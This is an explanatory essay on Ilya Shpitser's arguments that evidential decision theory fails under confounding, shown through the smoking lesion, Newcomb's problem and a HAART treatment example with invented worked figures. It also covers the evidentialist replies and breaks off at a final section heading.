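# Ilya Shpitser's arguments on evidential and causal decision theory

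## What do evidential and causal decision theory disagree about?

Ilya Shpitser is a researcher in causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to work out what an action would change, often from data in which nobody controlled the action. He has worked at Johns Hopkins University, and much of his research concerns identification, the problem of determining which causal effects can be computed from observed frequencies and a diagram of what causes what, and by what formula. He works in the tradition of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who built a mathematics of cause and effect from such diagrams. The statistician Philip Dawid, who works in a neighbouring tradition, replied to a commentary by Shpitser in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2022). The commentary was on an approach Dawid had been advocating for over 20 years, and Dawid praised how readily Shpitser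 had taken it up.

Shpitser has also been a frequent and rather combative commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, decision theory and AI. He argued there that evidential decision theory (EDT) gives wrong answers whenever a hidden common cause links an action to an outcome, and that this happens in everyday medical data as well as in philosophers' puzzles. He also argued that its rival, causal decision theory (CDT), is the theory worth fixing, and that with the right causal graph it can solve even Newcomb's problem, which most people consider its main failure.

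Shpitser's arguments are spread across several comment threads. Two of the threads date from 2013. In one, under a post attributing EDT's bad verdicts to selection bias, he brought up his main example, an HIV treatment called HAART (highly active antiretroviral therapy). The other is under *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, a long defence of evidential reasoning by the user pallas. His other arguments appear in a thread on timelessness, an exchange with Caspar Oesterheld about which decision problems should be called "Newcomb-like", and a thread on whether counterfactuals are circular.

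### Two formulas

Both theories score each available action by its expected utility. One lists the possible outcomes, gives each a number for how good it is (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up. The action with the highest total wins. The disagreement is over which probability goes into the sum. Writing a for an action, o for an outcome and U(o) for its utility:

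EDT: expected utility of a = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

CDT: expected utility of a = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

P(o | a) is ordinary conditional probability. With a big enough table of past cases, and a new case just like them, one can estimate it by finding the rows in which a happened and counting how often o happened too. P(o | do(a)) is the probability of o if someone sets a from outside, overriding whatever would normally have brought it about. Pearl introduced the do( ) notation in the 1990s. Philosophers had already stated CDT with other tools, but Shpitser argues from Pearl's version.

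CDT's formula uses the interventional probability of what would happen if you took an action, which is easy to confuse with the counterfactual probability of what would have happened if you had acted differently. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the field, distinguishes interventional questions, about what would happen if everyone in a population got some treatment, from counterfactual ones, about what would have happened to a particular individual given what actually happened. Suppose someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip, and you call heads and lose. The interventional effect of calling heads rather than tails is zero, because either call wins half the time. But the counterfactual answer is that you would have won by calling tails, given that this coin came up tails.

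### Common causes

Evidential and causal decision theory can disagree only when P(o | a) and P(o | do(a)) differ. They differ most often because of a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome that makes the two correlate even if the action has no effect on the outcome.

Shpitser uses siblings' eye colours to answer the idea that a robust enough correlation is a causal relationship. The eye colours of siblings are stably correlated, but nobody thinks that one sibling's eye colour causes the other's. They have a common cause, so the causal graph is A ← U → B, where A and B are the two eye colours and U is whatever the siblings share. Learning that a man has blue eyes raises the probability that his sister has them, but giving him blue contact lenses does not.

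That picture is a small causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly cause which. On such a graph, do(a) means deleting every arrow that points into a, setting a to the chosen value, and leaving the rest alone. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that an intervention makes a variable independent of its parents, the variables whose arrows pointed into it. In his illustration, people in a treatment group take something because the experimenters pay them to. Outside the experiment, people take it out of concern for their health, so taking it is a sign of other healthy habits. Inside the experiment, it is a sign only of being in the treatment group. Randomised trials work for the same reason, because the coin toss that assigns the treatment has no connection with anything else about the patient.

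### The smoking lesion

The standard example against EDT is a puzzle called the smoking lesion. In this puzzle, unlike in reality, smoking does not cause cancer. Some people have a lesion that makes them more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Among people with the lesion, smokers and non-smokers get cancer equally often, and the same is true among people without it. You would enjoy smoking, but you do not know whether you have the lesion. Should you smoke?

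Some invented numbers make the disagreement exact. Say that 20% of people have the lesion, that 80% of those with it smoke, and that 20% of those without it do. The risk of cancer is 50% with the lesion and 5% without. In a population of 1,000 the cases fall like this:

| | Smokers | Cancers among them | Non-smokers | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion (200 people) | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 |
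| No lesion (800 people) | 160 | 8 | 640 | 32 |
| Everyone (1,000 people) | 320 | 88 | 680 | 52 |

EDT uses the bottom row, where 88 of the 320 smokers (27.5%) and 52 of the 680 non-smokers (about 7.6%) get cancer. Smoking therefore appears to be evidence of a much higher cancer risk.

CDT compares the cancer risk if all 1,000 people were made to smoke with the risk if all were stopped from smoking. Neither intervention changes who has the lesion. In both cases, 100 of the 200 people with the lesion and 40 of the 800 without it would get cancer. That is 140 cancers in 1,000, a risk of 14%.

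A recommendation also requires utilities. Suppose the pleasure of smoking has a utility of 1 and cancer has a utility of −100. Under EDT, smoking scores 1 − 27.5 = −26.5 and abstaining scores about −7.6, so EDT recommends abstaining. Under CDT, smoking scores 1 − 14 = −13 and abstaining scores −14, so CDT recommends smoking. EDT would switch to smoking only if the pleasure were worth more than about a fifth of the harm of cancer, while CDT recommends smoking if there is any pleasure at all.

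It helps to write the two risks side by side, splitting each according to whether the smoker has the lesion:

P(cancer | smoke) = P(cancer | smoke, lesion) × P(lesion | smoke) + P(cancer | smoke, no lesion) × P(no lesion | smoke) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.275

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = P(cancer | smoke, lesion) × P(lesion) + P(cancer | smoke, no lesion) × P(no lesion) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.14

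The two sums use the same cancer risks but weight them differently. EDT uses the lesion's frequency among smokers (160 out of 320, or one half), while CDT uses its frequency among everybody (one fifth). CDT's sum is the simplest case of what statisticians call the g-formula, which computes the result of an intervention from observed frequencies, given a suitable causal graph. In the thread under *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, Shpitser set a problem he called "isomorphic to the smoking lesion", in which doctors decide who gets a drug by looking at patients' vital signs. He solved it with the same formula, with the vital signs in place of the lesion.

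Most people who encounter the puzzle think CDT gives the right answer. Defenders of EDT have often agreed that one should smoke and denied that EDT implies otherwise. One such argument, the "tickle defence", is that the lesion works through a craving that a would-be smoker can already feel.

### Why the table is not enough

The calculation of the 14% used the information that the lesion causes both the smoking and the cancer, which is not in the table. This is easy to miss because graphs with arrows have two different uses.

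The table gives a joint distribution, which is how often each combination of lesion, smoking and cancer occurs. A Bayesian network is a diagram that encodes only the independences in such a distribution. This table contains one independence. Once you know whether someone has the lesion, learning whether they smoke doesn't change your estimate of their cancer risk. The graphs smoking ← lesion → cancer, smoking → lesion → cancer, and cancer → lesion → smoking all encode this independence. As Bayesian networks they are interchangeable, and each can reproduce every number in the table.

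Read as causal graphs, the three stories describe different worlds. Suppose the true one were smoking → lesion → cancer, so that smoking causes the lesion and the lesion causes cancer. Then making everyone smoke would give half of them the lesion, and the risk of cancer would be 27.5% under do(smoke), compared with 7.6% under do(not smoke). Stopping smoking would be excellent advice, and a researcher who used the formula that gives 14% would be badly wrong. More records of the same kind would not show which story is true, because all three predict the same records. Choosing between them requires an experiment or knowledge from elsewhere, such as that people are born with the lesion.

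Shpitser has returned to this point over many years. In one comment in *All of IlyaShpitser's Comments + Replies*, he responds to a post claiming that an EDT agent who finds a causal structure matching its statistical beliefs will make the same decisions as a CDT agent with that structure. He objects that A → B → C and A ← B ← C match the same statistical beliefs, and that causal and statistical graphs are different kinds of object. Elsewhere he says that what makes a problem causal is a gap between the "larger" distribution of interest and the "smaller" one for which data is available. In the ice cream thread, he borrows Pearl's analogy that a complete description of how light reflects off a cup lets a computer draw the cup from any angle, but does not include what the cup will look like after someone smashes it on the table.

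Much of Shpitser's case against EDT depends on a point he made in the same thread, that "confounder" is a causal word. One needs a causal model to say which variables are confounders. The three graphs support this, since the lesion is a common cause of smoking and cancer in only one of them, and you cannot work out which graph is correct from the table alone. So on his view, a theory that uses only the joint distribution cannot include a rule such as "adjust for the confounders", because it cannot identify them. Several people on LessWrong denied that EDT is limited to the joint distribution.

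### Newcomb's problem

In the smoking lesion CDT gets the comfortable answer. There is another famous problem in which many people think that it does not.

Omega, a being that is extremely good at predicting what people will do, puts two boxes in front of you, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Omega has already predicted your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. Omega cannot change the contents now. Should you take only the opaque box or both?

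EDT is usually thought to recommend taking only the opaque box. If Omega is right 99% of the time, taking only that box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. CDT is usually thought to recommend taking both, because your choice has no effect on whether the million is there. Whatever the probability that it is, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

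The philosopher David Lewis held that EDT's answer here amounts to an irrational policy of managing the news, that is, acting to receive good news instead of to bring about good outcomes. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) question this charge in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. They grant that it can seem strange to let your action A change the probability of an earlier state K that A cannot affect. But they say the opposite view can also seem right. If you want to know how much utility you would get from doing A, you should look only at worlds in which you do A, and the probability of K in those worlds is P(K | A). With the lesion as K and smoking as A, this is the same choice of weights as before, one half or one fifth. Their argument is somewhat persuasive in Newcomb's problem, where nearly everyone who takes one box gets a million, but much less so in the lesion case.

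A third puzzle, Newcomb's Soda, makes it harder to side with EDT in Newcomb's problem and CDT in the smoking lesion. In this puzzle, which Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2010, experimenters give you one of two sodas at random. One causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and the other a desire for vanilla. You win $1,000,000 if you drank the chocolate-inducing soda, and $1,000 for picking vanilla ice cream, whichever soda you drank. Suppose 90% of people choose the flavour their soda favours. Pallas calculates that EDT's expected values are $900,000 for chocolate and $101,000 for vanilla. Under CDT, the chance that you drank the chocolate-inducing soda stays at one half whichever flavour you pick, so chocolate is worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000. The puzzle combines the prizes of Newcomb's problem with the causal graph of the smoking lesion, and the soda is the common cause.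 Pallas picks chocolate, provided the earlier subjects also knew about the link between sodas and ice cream. Someone who wants to take one box and also to smoke has to find a difference between the problems other than the size of the correlation.

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, as Schwarz reports their view, suggest that everyone should compute expected utilities from conditional probabilities. On their view, EDT and CDT disagree about a question of fact, whether the agent's own act is an intervention, and not about what rationality requires. Conditioning on the act gives CDT's answer if the act is an intervention, and so cut off from its usual causes, but EDT's answer if those causes produce it as they do anybody else's. On this reading, the disagreement about the smoking lesion is over whether a person who deliberates about smoking has escaped the influence that made so many of the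 other 320 smokers smoke.

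## Why does Shpitser say evidential decision theory fails on ordinary medical data?

Shpitser found much of LessWrong's decision theory "a bit sterile" because it was so far from problems that people actually need to solve. In his main example, the problem is to work out whether a drug called HAART is killing HIV patients. Those who get it die more often than those who don't, because doctors give it to people who are already very sick, and nobody has recorded how sick they were.

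A commenter objected that this is a question for statisticians and not for a decision theory, so Shpitser restated it as a decision. A new patient comes in from the same population, you want to keep him alive, and you have to decide whether to put him on HAART. Shpitser added that you go to jail for malpractice if you get it wrong.

### The HAART problem

The full version has two doses and five variables:

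- A0 is whether the patient gets a first dose, which a coin toss decides.
- L is the patient's vital signs, which someone records some time later.
- A1 is whether the patient gets a second dose, which a doctor decides by looking at A0 and L.
- Y is whether the patient dies.
- U is the patient's underlying health, which affects both L and Y and which nobody records.

The causal graph is A0 → L → A1 → Y, with further arrows A0 → A1, A0 → Y, U → L and U → Y. Shpitser stipulates that this graph is correct and that you have unlimited records of A0, L, A1 and Y. You know only where the new patient comes from. You have to choose in advance whether to give him both doses, only the first, only the second, or neither.

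Shpitser takes EDT to compare the death rates of the treated and the untreated. It would give both doses, rather than none, if and only if

E[Y | A0 = yes, A1 = yes] < E[Y | A0 = no, A1 = no]

Here E[Y | …] is the average of Y among the matching records. Counting a death as 1 and a survival as 0, that is simply their death rate. Shpitser's own answer is to choose the doses a0 and a1 that make this sum as small as possible:

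Σ over L of E[Y | A1 = a1, L, A0 = a0] × p(L | A0 = a0)

This is the g-formula for two treatments in a row. Its weights are the frequencies of good and poor vitals among patients who had the same first dose, whereas the weights in the smoking lesion case are frequencies in the whole population.

The arrangement Shpitser describes occurs in real medical practice. According to the review *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies*, doctors before 2016 started antiretroviral treatment only once a patient's count of CD4 immune cells had fallen below a threshold, and the treatment then raised the count. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes the same pattern with methotrexate, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. A patient's level of disability predicts both whether the patient will get the drug and whether the patient will survive, and the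 drug lowers the disability.

### A worked example

Shpitser gave no figures, so these are invented for illustration. Of 20,000 patients, half are frail and half are robust, and a random half of each group gets the first dose. At the check-up, 90% of the frail patients who didn't get the dose have poor vitals, compared with 70% of those who did. For robust patients, the figures are 30% and 10%. Doctors then give the second dose to 90% of the patients with poor vitals and 10% of the rest. Without either dose, the risk of death is 60% for frail patients and 20% for robust patients, and each dose lowers it by 2 percentage points.

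In this world, HAART helps everyone a little. If everybody got both doses, 36% would die, which is the average of 56% and 16% (18% minus 2 points). If nobody got any, 40% would die.

In the records, however, patients who got both doses died more often than those who got neither. Of the 4,200 who got both, 1,992 died (47.4%), compared with 1,200 of the 4,200 who got neither (28.6%). Anyone who followed the rule that Shpitser attributes to EDT would therefore withhold a drug that saves lives. The comparison is unfair because about 79% of the patients who got both doses were frail, versus about 21% of those who got neither.

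Frailty is not in the records, but vitals are, so the natural next step is to compare patients whose vitals were alike:

| Doses | Vitals | Patients with these doses and vitals | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Poor | 3,600 | 1,836 | 51% |
| Both | Good | 600 | 156 | 26% |
| Neither | Poor | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| Neither | Good | 3,600 | 900 | 25% |

The method that worked for the smoking lesion was to average such rates, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. Half of the 20,000 patients had poor vitals, so the averages are 38.5% with both doses and 37.5% with neither. The gap is much smaller, but HAART still appears to increase deaths. It would appear harmful under any other weights too, as long as they were the same for the treated and the untreated, because the treated die more often in both groups.

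The g-formula uses different weights for the two plans. Poor vitals occurred in 40% of the patients who had the first dose and 60% of those who did not:

Both doses: 0.4 × 51% + 0.6 × 26% = 36%

Neither dose: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%

These are the true figures. The same calculations for all four plans show more clearly where the other methods go wrong:

| Plan | Raw death rate | Adjusted by overall vitals | g-formula |
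|---|---|---|---|
| Both doses | 47.4% | 38.5% | 36% |
| First dose only | 29.7% | 40.5% | 38% |
| Second dose only | 46.3% | 35.5% | 38% |
| Neither | 28.6% | 37.5% | 40% |

The raw rates rank the best plan last and the worst plan first. Adjusting by overall vitals gives the correct effect for the second dose, which lowers the death rate by 2 points whether or not the patient had the first. But the adjusted figures also show the first dose raising the death rate by 3 points, when it actually lowers it by 2. A doctor who trusted them would skip the first dose and give only the second.

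### Why the usual adjustment fails

L is a confounder for the second dose, because doctors used the vitals to decide whom to treat again, and the vitals also help predict who would die. An analysis therefore has to adjust for L. But L is also an effect of the first dose, so comparing patients with equal vitals biases the comparison between those who had that dose and those who did not.

The drug usually improves vitals, so poor vitals after the first dose are a bad sign. Among patients with poor vitals, 87.5% of those who had the dose are frail, compared with 75% of those who did not. Frail patients' risk of death is 40 percentage points higher than robust patients', so the extra 12.5 points of frailty add 5 points to the death rate. The dose itself lowers the death rate by 2 points, so it appears to raise it by 3. The same thing happens among patients with good vitals, where 25% of those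 who had the dose are frail, compared with 12.5% of those who did not.

Statisticians call a variable like L, which is a common effect of two others, a collider. Among cases with the same value of a collider, its causes are correlated, even when a coin toss has made them independent overall. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, an analysis of a diabetes trial, describes the same problem with HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. Earlier treatment and unmeasured risk both affect HbA1c, so an ordinary regression that adjusts for it gives a biased estimate of the earlier treatment's effect.

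Another fault Shpitser mentions is that holding L fixed blocks the causal path from the first dose through L to death. This causes no problem in the invented example, where vitals affect survival only through the second dose. But if better vitals themselves improved survival, comparing patients with equal vitals would hide part of the drug's benefit.

Shpitser says that the field of causal inference got this kind of problem wrong until the late 1980s. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* credits the epidemiologist James Robins with showing that the g-formula gives the average outcome under a treatment strategy even when past treatment affects the confounders, which is called time-varying confounding. This example suits Shpitser's purpose because someone who has learned to "control for confounders" from the smoking lesion will still get it wrong.

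### How the formula works without the missing variable

One commenter told Shpitser that the problem had no single right answer, since the answer would depend on your prior for the unrecorded confounder. It doesn't. Writing the g-formula with U put back in shows why:

Σ over L of p(L | a0) × Σ over U of p(U | a0, L) × E[Y | a0, a1, U] = Σ over U of p(U) × E[Y | a0, a1, U]

The inner sum on the left is the death rate in one group of records, such as the 51%. It uses p(U | a0, L), without a1, because the doctors chose the second dose using only A0 and L. Among patients who match on both, those who got the second dose are no frailer than those who didn't. Summing over L then gives the share of frail people among everyone with the same a0. Among those who got the first dose, this is 87.5% of the 40% with poor vitals plus 25% of the 60% with good vitals, or 50%. Among those who didn't, it is 75%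 of the 60% with poor vitals plus 12.5% of the 40% with good vitals, also 50%. The coin toss guarantees that these shares are equal. The right-hand side is the death rate if everyone were given the doses a0 and a1, and you can calculate it without knowing who is frail.

The formula depends on the graph being correct. If the doctors also noticed how ill a patient looked, acted on it and didn't write it down, there would be an arrow from U to A1 and the formula would give a wrong answer. Shpitser stipulates that this didn't happen, but in real research it has to be assumed. *gfoRmula*, which introduces software for such calculations, says the assumption that the data include enough covariates can't be tested.

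For every kind of patient, the records must also include some who were treated and some who weren't. In the example, doctors treated 10% of patients with good vitals and left 10% of those with poor vitals untreated. If they had followed a strict threshold, half of the sum would have no death rates to use. Real HIV data are therefore harder to work with than the data in the HAART problem. This doesn't help EDT, since the raw death rates are misleading either way.

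### Four problems of increasing difficulty

In the ice cream thread, Shpitser put the HAART case into a series of four problems. He asked users of EDT for one concrete algorithm that solves them all "without using any causal vocabulary". In each, the new patient comes from the same group as the old ones, you learn nothing else about him, and you know the correct causal graph. The formulas give the death rate (or, in the last problem, the cancer rate) under treatment a:

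| Problem | Causal graph | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | A → Y | E[Y \| a] |
| Recorded confounder C | C → A → Y, C → Y | Σ over c of E[Y \| a, c] p(c) |
| Time-varying confounder L | The HAART graph | Σ over L of E[Y \| a1, L, a0] p(L \| a0) |
| Hidden confounder U, measured intermediate W | A → W → Y, U → A, U → Y | Σ over w of p(w \| a) Σ over a′ of E[Y \| w, a′] p(a′) |

In the randomised trial, comparing raw death rates is correct, and EDT and CDT agree.

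Shpitser called the problem in which the confounder is recorded "isomorphic to the smoking lesion". In this problem, the doctors recorded all the vitals, C, that they used to choose whom to treat. The graphs match, with C in place of the lesion. The new patient's vitals are unknown, just as you don't know whether you have the lesion.

But the hospital has a record of C for every past patient, while in the usual version of the puzzle nobody has recorded who has the lesion. You couldn't calculate the sum over c from the frequencies of smoking and cancer alone. CDT still gives an answer in the puzzle because we are told that smoking has no effect on cancer. The doctor isn't told the drug's effect and has to work it out from the records. This makes the medical problem a harder test of whether a theory can learn from data, although the data it needs are available.

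The last problem has a hidden confounder that affects the treatment directly, which seems to make it unsolvable. Shpitser's example is a hypothetical study of whether eating faeces prevents stomach cancer. Eating faeces protects people only by giving them certain gut bacteria, W, which the researchers can measure. An unrecorded trait that leads some people to eat faeces unprompted may also make them more likely to get cancer.

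The front-door formula breaks the effect into two links. Nothing confounds the link from A to W, so p(w | a) is the causal effect of A on W. The link from W to Y is confounded only through A, so adjusting for A removes the confounding. Multiplying the two results and summing over the values of W gives the effect of A on Y.

Suppose half of people are at high risk, and that 80% of them and 20% of the others do it. Of those who do it, 80% have the bacteria, compared with 20% of those who don't. The cancer risk is 60% for high-risk people and 20% for the others, minus 10 percentage points for anyone with the bacteria. The raw cancer rates are then 44% for those who do it and 26% for those who don't, so doing it looks dangerous.

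Now split people by both A and W. With the bacteria, 42% of those who do it and 18% of those who don't get cancer. Half the population does it, so the adjusted rate is 30%. Without the bacteria the rates are 52% and 28%, and the adjusted rate is 40%. The last step is to weight these by how often each treatment leads to the bacteria:

Treated: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 40% = 32%

Untreated: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 40% = 38%

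The calculation gives the correct answer, that the treatment prevents 6 cancers per 100 people, without using anybody's risk group. It relies on two strong assumptions, that the treatment works only through the bacteria and that the hidden factor affects the bacteria only through the treatment. The second is rather doubtful, since diet could easily affect both gut bacteria and cancer risk. Shpitser claims only that if you know the graph, there is a right answer and a known way to get it.

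### Why Shpitser blames EDT's language

Each of the four formulas combines observed frequencies and contains no do( ), so anyone with the records can calculate it, whichever decision theory they prefer. But they need a reason to use one formula rather than another.

The frequencies in the HAART records are compatible with a drug that saves 4 patients in 100 and with one that kills 1 in 100. Suppose the vitals had been taken before either dose, doctors had used them to choose who got both doses, and there was no hidden factor. The frequencies could be the same, but L would be a confounder, and the correct method would be to adjust for it using the overall distribution of vitals. HAART would then raise the death rate from 37.5% to 38.5%.

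The dates on the records show whether the vitals came before the first dose. But to draw causal conclusions from that order, you have to assume that later events don't cause earlier ones, which is a causal assumption that isn't in the frequencies. The dates also don't show whether a hidden factor affects both the vitals and the deaths.

Shpitser concludes that EDT's fault is in its language. He says it would be wrong to describe EDT as handling confounders badly, because "it doesn't even have confounders in its universe of discourse". On his reading, the textbook definition limits EDT to the joint distribution, so a better estimate or algorithm would not help. Shpitser made a similar complaint about factor analysis, a statistical method for summarising many test scores with a few underlying numbers. When asked whether a perfect factor model would mean that a single inborn number determines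 how well we think, he replied that "determines" is a causal word.

The argument is convincing against a theory limited to the joint distribution. Several commenters answered that no sensible evidentialist would use raw frequencies for a new patient. Shpitser replied that anyone who chooses a formula based on which variables are confounders is already using causal decision theory.

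## Can evidential decision theory get the right answer without becoming causal?

The evidentialists who answered Shpitser agreed that patients should get HAART, but thought he had put the wrong conditional probability into EDT's formula. They disagreed about which probability belongs there, and some of their proposals are much stronger than others.

### Choosing a better reference class

The 2013 post that started the HAART thread blames selection bias. Rich people throw away expensive things more often than poor people do, but nobody should throw out a good television in the hope of turning out to be rich. Someone who did it for that reason would not be typical of people who throw away expensive things, so their average wealth would not be evidence about his own. According to the post, a would-be smoker makes the same mistake if she treats herself as a random smoker. She should estimate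 her risk from a reference class of people sufficiently like her who smoked in sufficiently similar circumstances.

The author also imagines a population in which everyone follows the naive version of EDT and nobody knows whether they have the lesion. None of them smokes, so the lesion and smoking are not correlated among them. If the records show a correlation, people who decided differently must have produced it. Sjölander (2026) makes the same point formally in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. If the lesion affects neither which theory people follow nor what they believe, it can affect smoking only if some people follow neither EDT nor CDT.

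This is a good reason to distrust the 27.5% figure for a smoker's cancer risk, but it doesn't provide a better figure. When a commenter suggested weighting past patients by their similarity to the new one, Shpitser answered that the data were as he had described, and asked for the solution.

In the invented HAART figures, no obvious group of past patients gives the right answer. To get the true death rate of 36% with both doses, you have to weight poor vitals at 40%, but 86% of the patients who got both doses had poor vitals. The 40% is how often poor vitals follow a first dose, which is a fact about what the dose does. The post's author admitted not knowing what a more sophisticated EDT would look like.

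### The tickle defence

The philosopher Ellery Eells made a more definite proposal, the tickle defence. If the lesion leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, a would-be smoker who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking adds no further evidence.

The smoking table is compatible with this story. Suppose that 87.5% of people with the lesion feel the craving, compared with 12.5% of the others, and that 90% of those who feel it smoke, compared with 10% of those who don't. That produces the same 320 smokers and the same 88 cancers among them. But the cancer risk is 33.6% for people with the craving and 6.6% for people without it, whether or not they smoke. Her risk is therefore the same in either group if she smokes, so under EDT she should smoke if she enjoys it.

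This works only if the lesion acts through something she can detect. Eells thought that a common cause could influence an act only through the agent's beliefs and desires, not by changing her decision rule. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) reports Huttegger's objection that Eells never adequately explained how the agent comes to know those beliefs and desires fully.

The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, considers the case Eells ruled out, a lesion that changes how people decide without giving them a craving they could notice. EDT then seems to recommend paying a small sum to find out whether you have the lesion, then smoking whatever the result. Neal calls this clearly irrational. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, thinks such a lesion is impossible. He says of a similar test in Newcomb's problem that people face different problems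 before and after they learn the result, so different acts can be rational.

Even an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge can get the wrong answer. In a puzzle from *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an honest and very accurate predictor sends a homeowner a letter demanding money. The predictor sends it only if she has termites and won't pay, or has no termites and will pay. After reading the letter, an EDT agent pays, because paying would be evidence that she has no termites. The letter is a collider, like the vitals in the HAART problem. It depends on both the termites and the predicted payment, so the two become correlated for anyone who has received it.

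The tickle defence is of limited use in the HAART problem. A doctor who has no hunch about a patient's health can be confident that her choice is not evidence about it. But she still doesn't know how likely the patient is to die if she gives him the drug.

### "I give this patient HAART"

A LessWrong user called nshepperd tried to supply that number. The records describe what other doctors did, whereas EDT uses P(this patient dies | I give him HAART, the data). nshepperd argued that a doctor may use anything she knows to estimate this probability. For example, if half the records were about hamsters, nobody would count them. Shpitser objected that his problem contained no hamsters and asked again whether to give the drug.

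So nshepperd solved the problem in two stages, beginning with the second dose. By then the doctor knows whether the patient had the first dose and has seen his vitals. With the invented figures, the records give her these death rates:

| First dose | Vitals | Without second dose | With second dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Poor | 53% | 51% |
| Yes | Good | 28% | 26% |
| No | Poor | 50% | 48% |
| No | Good | 25% | 23% |

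The second dose lowers the risk by 2 points in every row. She can trust these comparisons because the earlier doctors looked only at the first dose and the vitals. So she will give the second dose whatever the vitals are.

Now she can decide about the first dose. She hasn't seen any vitals yet, so she averages over what they might turn out to be:

First dose: 0.4 × 51% + 0.6 × 26% = 36%

No first dose: 0.6 × 48% + 0.4 × 23% = 38%

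She gives both doses, which is correct, but she had to work backwards to reach that decision. If she had compared everyone who got the first dose with everyone who didn't, she would have found death rates of 37.2% and 38.8%, which reflect the earlier doctors' choices about the second dose and not her own.

Shpitser's version requires a plan made in advance. According to nshepperd, this requirement makes no difference, because a plan based only on the records has no link to this patient's hidden health. Conditioning on the plan therefore gives the same probability as imposing it.

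The two-stage solution uses the same arithmetic as the g-formula.

### Is this causal decision theory under another name?

Shpitser thought nshepperd had improved EDT so much that it had turned into CDT. He argued that if the event "I do X" obeys the standard axioms for do(x), it is do(x) in a different notation, and if it doesn't, it will give wrong answers. One of these axioms is that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. He also asked what evidentialists had done before Pearl invented do( ).

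In reply, nshepperd said that CDT doesn't have a monopoly on certain kinds of mathematics, any more than using Pythagoras's theorem commits you to "Pythagorean Decision Theory". Shpitser insisted that CDT does have such a monopoly. But nshepperd was right, because an epidemiologist can calculate a drug's effect without adopting any theory of rational choice, and an evidentialist can use the result. The theories also still disagree elsewhere, since nshepperd's EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem and CDT, as usually understood, takes two.

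Shpitser's other reply, that one joint distribution fits several causal graphs, is harder to answer. The smoking table would look the same whether quitting cut a smoker's risk from 27.5% to 7.6% or had no effect, so nobody can calculate P(cancer | I smoke) from the table alone.

Treat the graph as one more unknown, nshepperd suggested: give each possible graph a prior probability, update on the data, and average. Suppose a would-be smoker thinks the two graphs equally likely, and assumes that her own choice has no connection with whatever made other people smoke. The risk is 14% under the common-cause graph whatever she does, so:

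P(cancer | I smoke) = ½ × 27.5% + ½ × 14% = 20.75%

P(cancer | I don't smoke) = ½ × 7.6% + ½ × 14% = 10.8%

These are ordinary conditional probabilities, and they lead to sensible decisions. But more records of the same kind will never move her probability away from one half. Shpitser challenged nshepperd to produce one accepted definition of EDT that allows causal graphs. The usual definition doesn't mention causal graphs, but it also doesn't limit what the probabilities can be about.

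Her assumption about her own choice can also fail, as another LessWrong member, Vaniver, showed with an example. A man wakes in a dark room with no clock. In the past, the later it was, the more likely he was to get up. His boss's alarm rings at 7, and the man is late only if he arrives after his boss. The time is a common cause of whether he and his boss get up. If he conditions on staying in bed, it becomes more likely that it is still early and that his boss is asleep, so he stays in bed.

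nshepperd answered that such correlations normally exist because people look at the clock, and that they vanish for someone who hasn't looked. But Vaniver had ruled out a clock. Vaniver also pointed out that the graph had the same form as the one nshepperd had drawn for Newcomb's problem, where nshepperd kept the correlation. The mathematics could treat the two cases differently only if it depended on the variables' names. The weakest part of the "I do X" reply is that the agent has to judge which correlations in the records extend to her own decision, and EDT's formula does not provide a way to do this.

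### What goes into a decision theory?

Vaniver also noticed that people in the thread meant two different things by a decision theory. Some meant a method for choosing an action from a description of a problem, including any data, while others meant a method for choosing one from a finished model, with the probabilities already worked out.

Much of the dispute depends on what a decision theory is supposed to do. nshepperd wanted one that starts from a finished model. On this view, you find out that your shoelaces are undone by looking at your feet, and a decision theory is only for deciding whether to tie them. Similarly, statistics provides the probability that the patient will die if you treat him, and EDT uses that probability to decide whether to treat him. If that is all a decision theory does, the HAART problem is no objection to EDT.

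Shpitser wanted an algorithm that starts from the problem description, which means the theory needs a standard way of getting probabilities from data. The obvious method for EDT is to count the records in which the action occurred, and this fails. The obvious method for CDT is to build a causal model. Vaniver preferred to judge theories this way because turning a description into a model is most of the work in practice. Vaniver thought that a patched EDT at best rebuilds the model CDT would have used, and at worst does only part of that work.

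But Shpitser's test was not quite even-handed. By his own account, he gave CDT the causal graph and EDT only the joint distribution. If both theories start from a finished model, whoever prepares EDT's probabilities can use the graph too. If both start from raw records, neither has the graph. Shpitser justified the difference by saying that EDT can't use a graph, but nshepperd denied this.

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, gives Shpitser some support. If an evidentialist may adopt any conditional probabilities, she can stipulate that her P(cancer | smoking) equals CDT's P(cancer | do(smoking)), and the difference between the theories almost disappears. Vassend concludes that evidentialists must say which probabilities they can justify without causal reasoning. This is a fair demand of evidentialists who reject causation as metaphysically suspect, as many historically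 have. It has less force against nshepperd, who was happy to use causal graphs and disagreed with CDT only about what to do when your own act gives you new information.

### Adding the decision to the model

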